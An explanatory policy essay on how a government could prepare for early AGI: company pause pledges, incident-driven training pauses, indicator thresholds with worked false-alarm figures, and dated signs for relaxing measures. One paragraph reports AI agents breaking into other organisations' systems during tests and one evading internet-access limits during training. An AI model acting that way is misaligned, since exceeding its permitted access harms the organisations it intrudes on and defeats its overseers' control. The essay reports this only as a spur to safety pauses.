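A trigger works only if someone has to act on it. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out these commitments. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported this change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the newsletter Transformer covered it in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

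The argument for the change is that a company pausing on its own may not make anyone safer. If a less careful rival kept going, it would soon reach the same capabilities, and the company that had paused would have less influence over what happened next. The argument against it is that competition will probably be fiercest when AI is most dangerous, so the exception is likely to apply when a pause would be most useful. If every leading company adopted the same exception, each could cite the others as a reason to continue.

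Both arguments imply that a government shouldn't count on a voluntary pause to give it more time, since the company can change its promise before the trigger is reached. A law that applied to every developer would remove the problem of stopping alone, at least within one country.

Companies paused some work in 2026 in response to incidents rather than forecasts. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and one of OpenAI's had evaded limits on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August and paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

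An incident is hard to dispute, shows engineers what to fix, and can change priorities. OpenAI reports that its documented staff time on safety and alignment work rose by 77% between January and September, with growth picking up after the July incident. But an incident usually means some harm has already happened, so this kind of trigger gives little or no warning. Small incidents can warn of larger ones, though, if companies have to report them. OpenAI has called for laws requiring AI companies to report how far AI is speeding up their research.

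Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result caused a dramatic change in policy. They prefer to use indicators for regular assessment. This avoids a serious mistake when a test turns out to be flawed, but a review with no consequences is easy to ignore. A ministry could decide in advance who must hold the review, within how many weeks, and what will happen unless that person gives written reasons against it.

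It could also require more evidence for expensive responses than for cheap ones. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80% chance of detecting a real change in time. If the ministry acts when any one is reached, it will catch 99% of real changes but have a false alarm in 27% of ordinary years. If it waits for two, it will catch 90% and have a false alarm in only 3%. It could therefore start a review when one indicator is reached and release the money when two are. Real indicators aren't independent, because the same new model affects all of them, so both rules would perform worse than these figures suggest.

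### When to relax

The ministry also needs to decide what signs would make it stop preparing for an early arrival of AGI. Otherwise it can take every year without AGI to mean only that AGI is closer. Each sign needs a date, because without one the ministry can always dismiss a slowdown by expecting the next model to be better.

| Sign | Date to check | What the ministry might relax |
|---|---|---|
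| No model completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in independent tests | End of 2027 | Emergency measures for AGI before 2030 |
| No model meets an employer's standard on private samples of real office work | End of 2028 | Plans for sudden job losses |
| The leading AI companies' combined revenue less than doubles in a year | Each year to 2030 | Plans for rapid economic change |
| People use generative AI in less than 10% of US working hours | End of 2030 | The same |

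The dates are judgments, but published forecasts and trends give a starting point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts expected AI to pass the eight-hour mark by 2030 and superforecasters by 2028. Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. On the recent trend, AI would get there between late 2026 and early 2027. If it hasn't by the end of 2027, it will be at least nine months behind even the slower trend. If the ministry thought such a delay was three times as likely if AGI wasn't coming by 2031 as if it was, its estimate of the chance of AGI by then would fall from 20% to about 8%, low enough to favour the late plan.

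Revenue is still growing far too fast to count as such a sign. Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for. Falling below a doubling would be a sharp change, but something like a price war could cause it, so officials should also check whether use had slowed.

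Weak economic effects are a reason to relax plans for jobs but a poor reason to relax security, because an attacker can use a capable system before most firms have adopted it. If progress slows, the ministry should also ask why. If companies or governments had deliberately paused training, flat test scores would show that the pause was working but would be weak evidence of how hard AGI is to build. If METR's tasks are again too short to measure the best models, there may be no valid result by the end of 2027, and the ministry should not treat a missing result as a low one.

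Expert opinion has also changed too quickly to be a good signal on its own. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he said they were transforming his profession. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that its host recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion was already moving back by the time he published it. A ministry that had closed its programme during those months would have had to rebuild it almost immediately.

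The ministry would be safer relaxing its measures in stages, after a sign has lasted a year. It could start with those that are expensive to keep and quick to restart, such as stocks of emergency equipment that it can buy again within weeks. It should be slower to dismiss a team of specialists that took three years to hire, even if the team would cost more to keep than the equipment.
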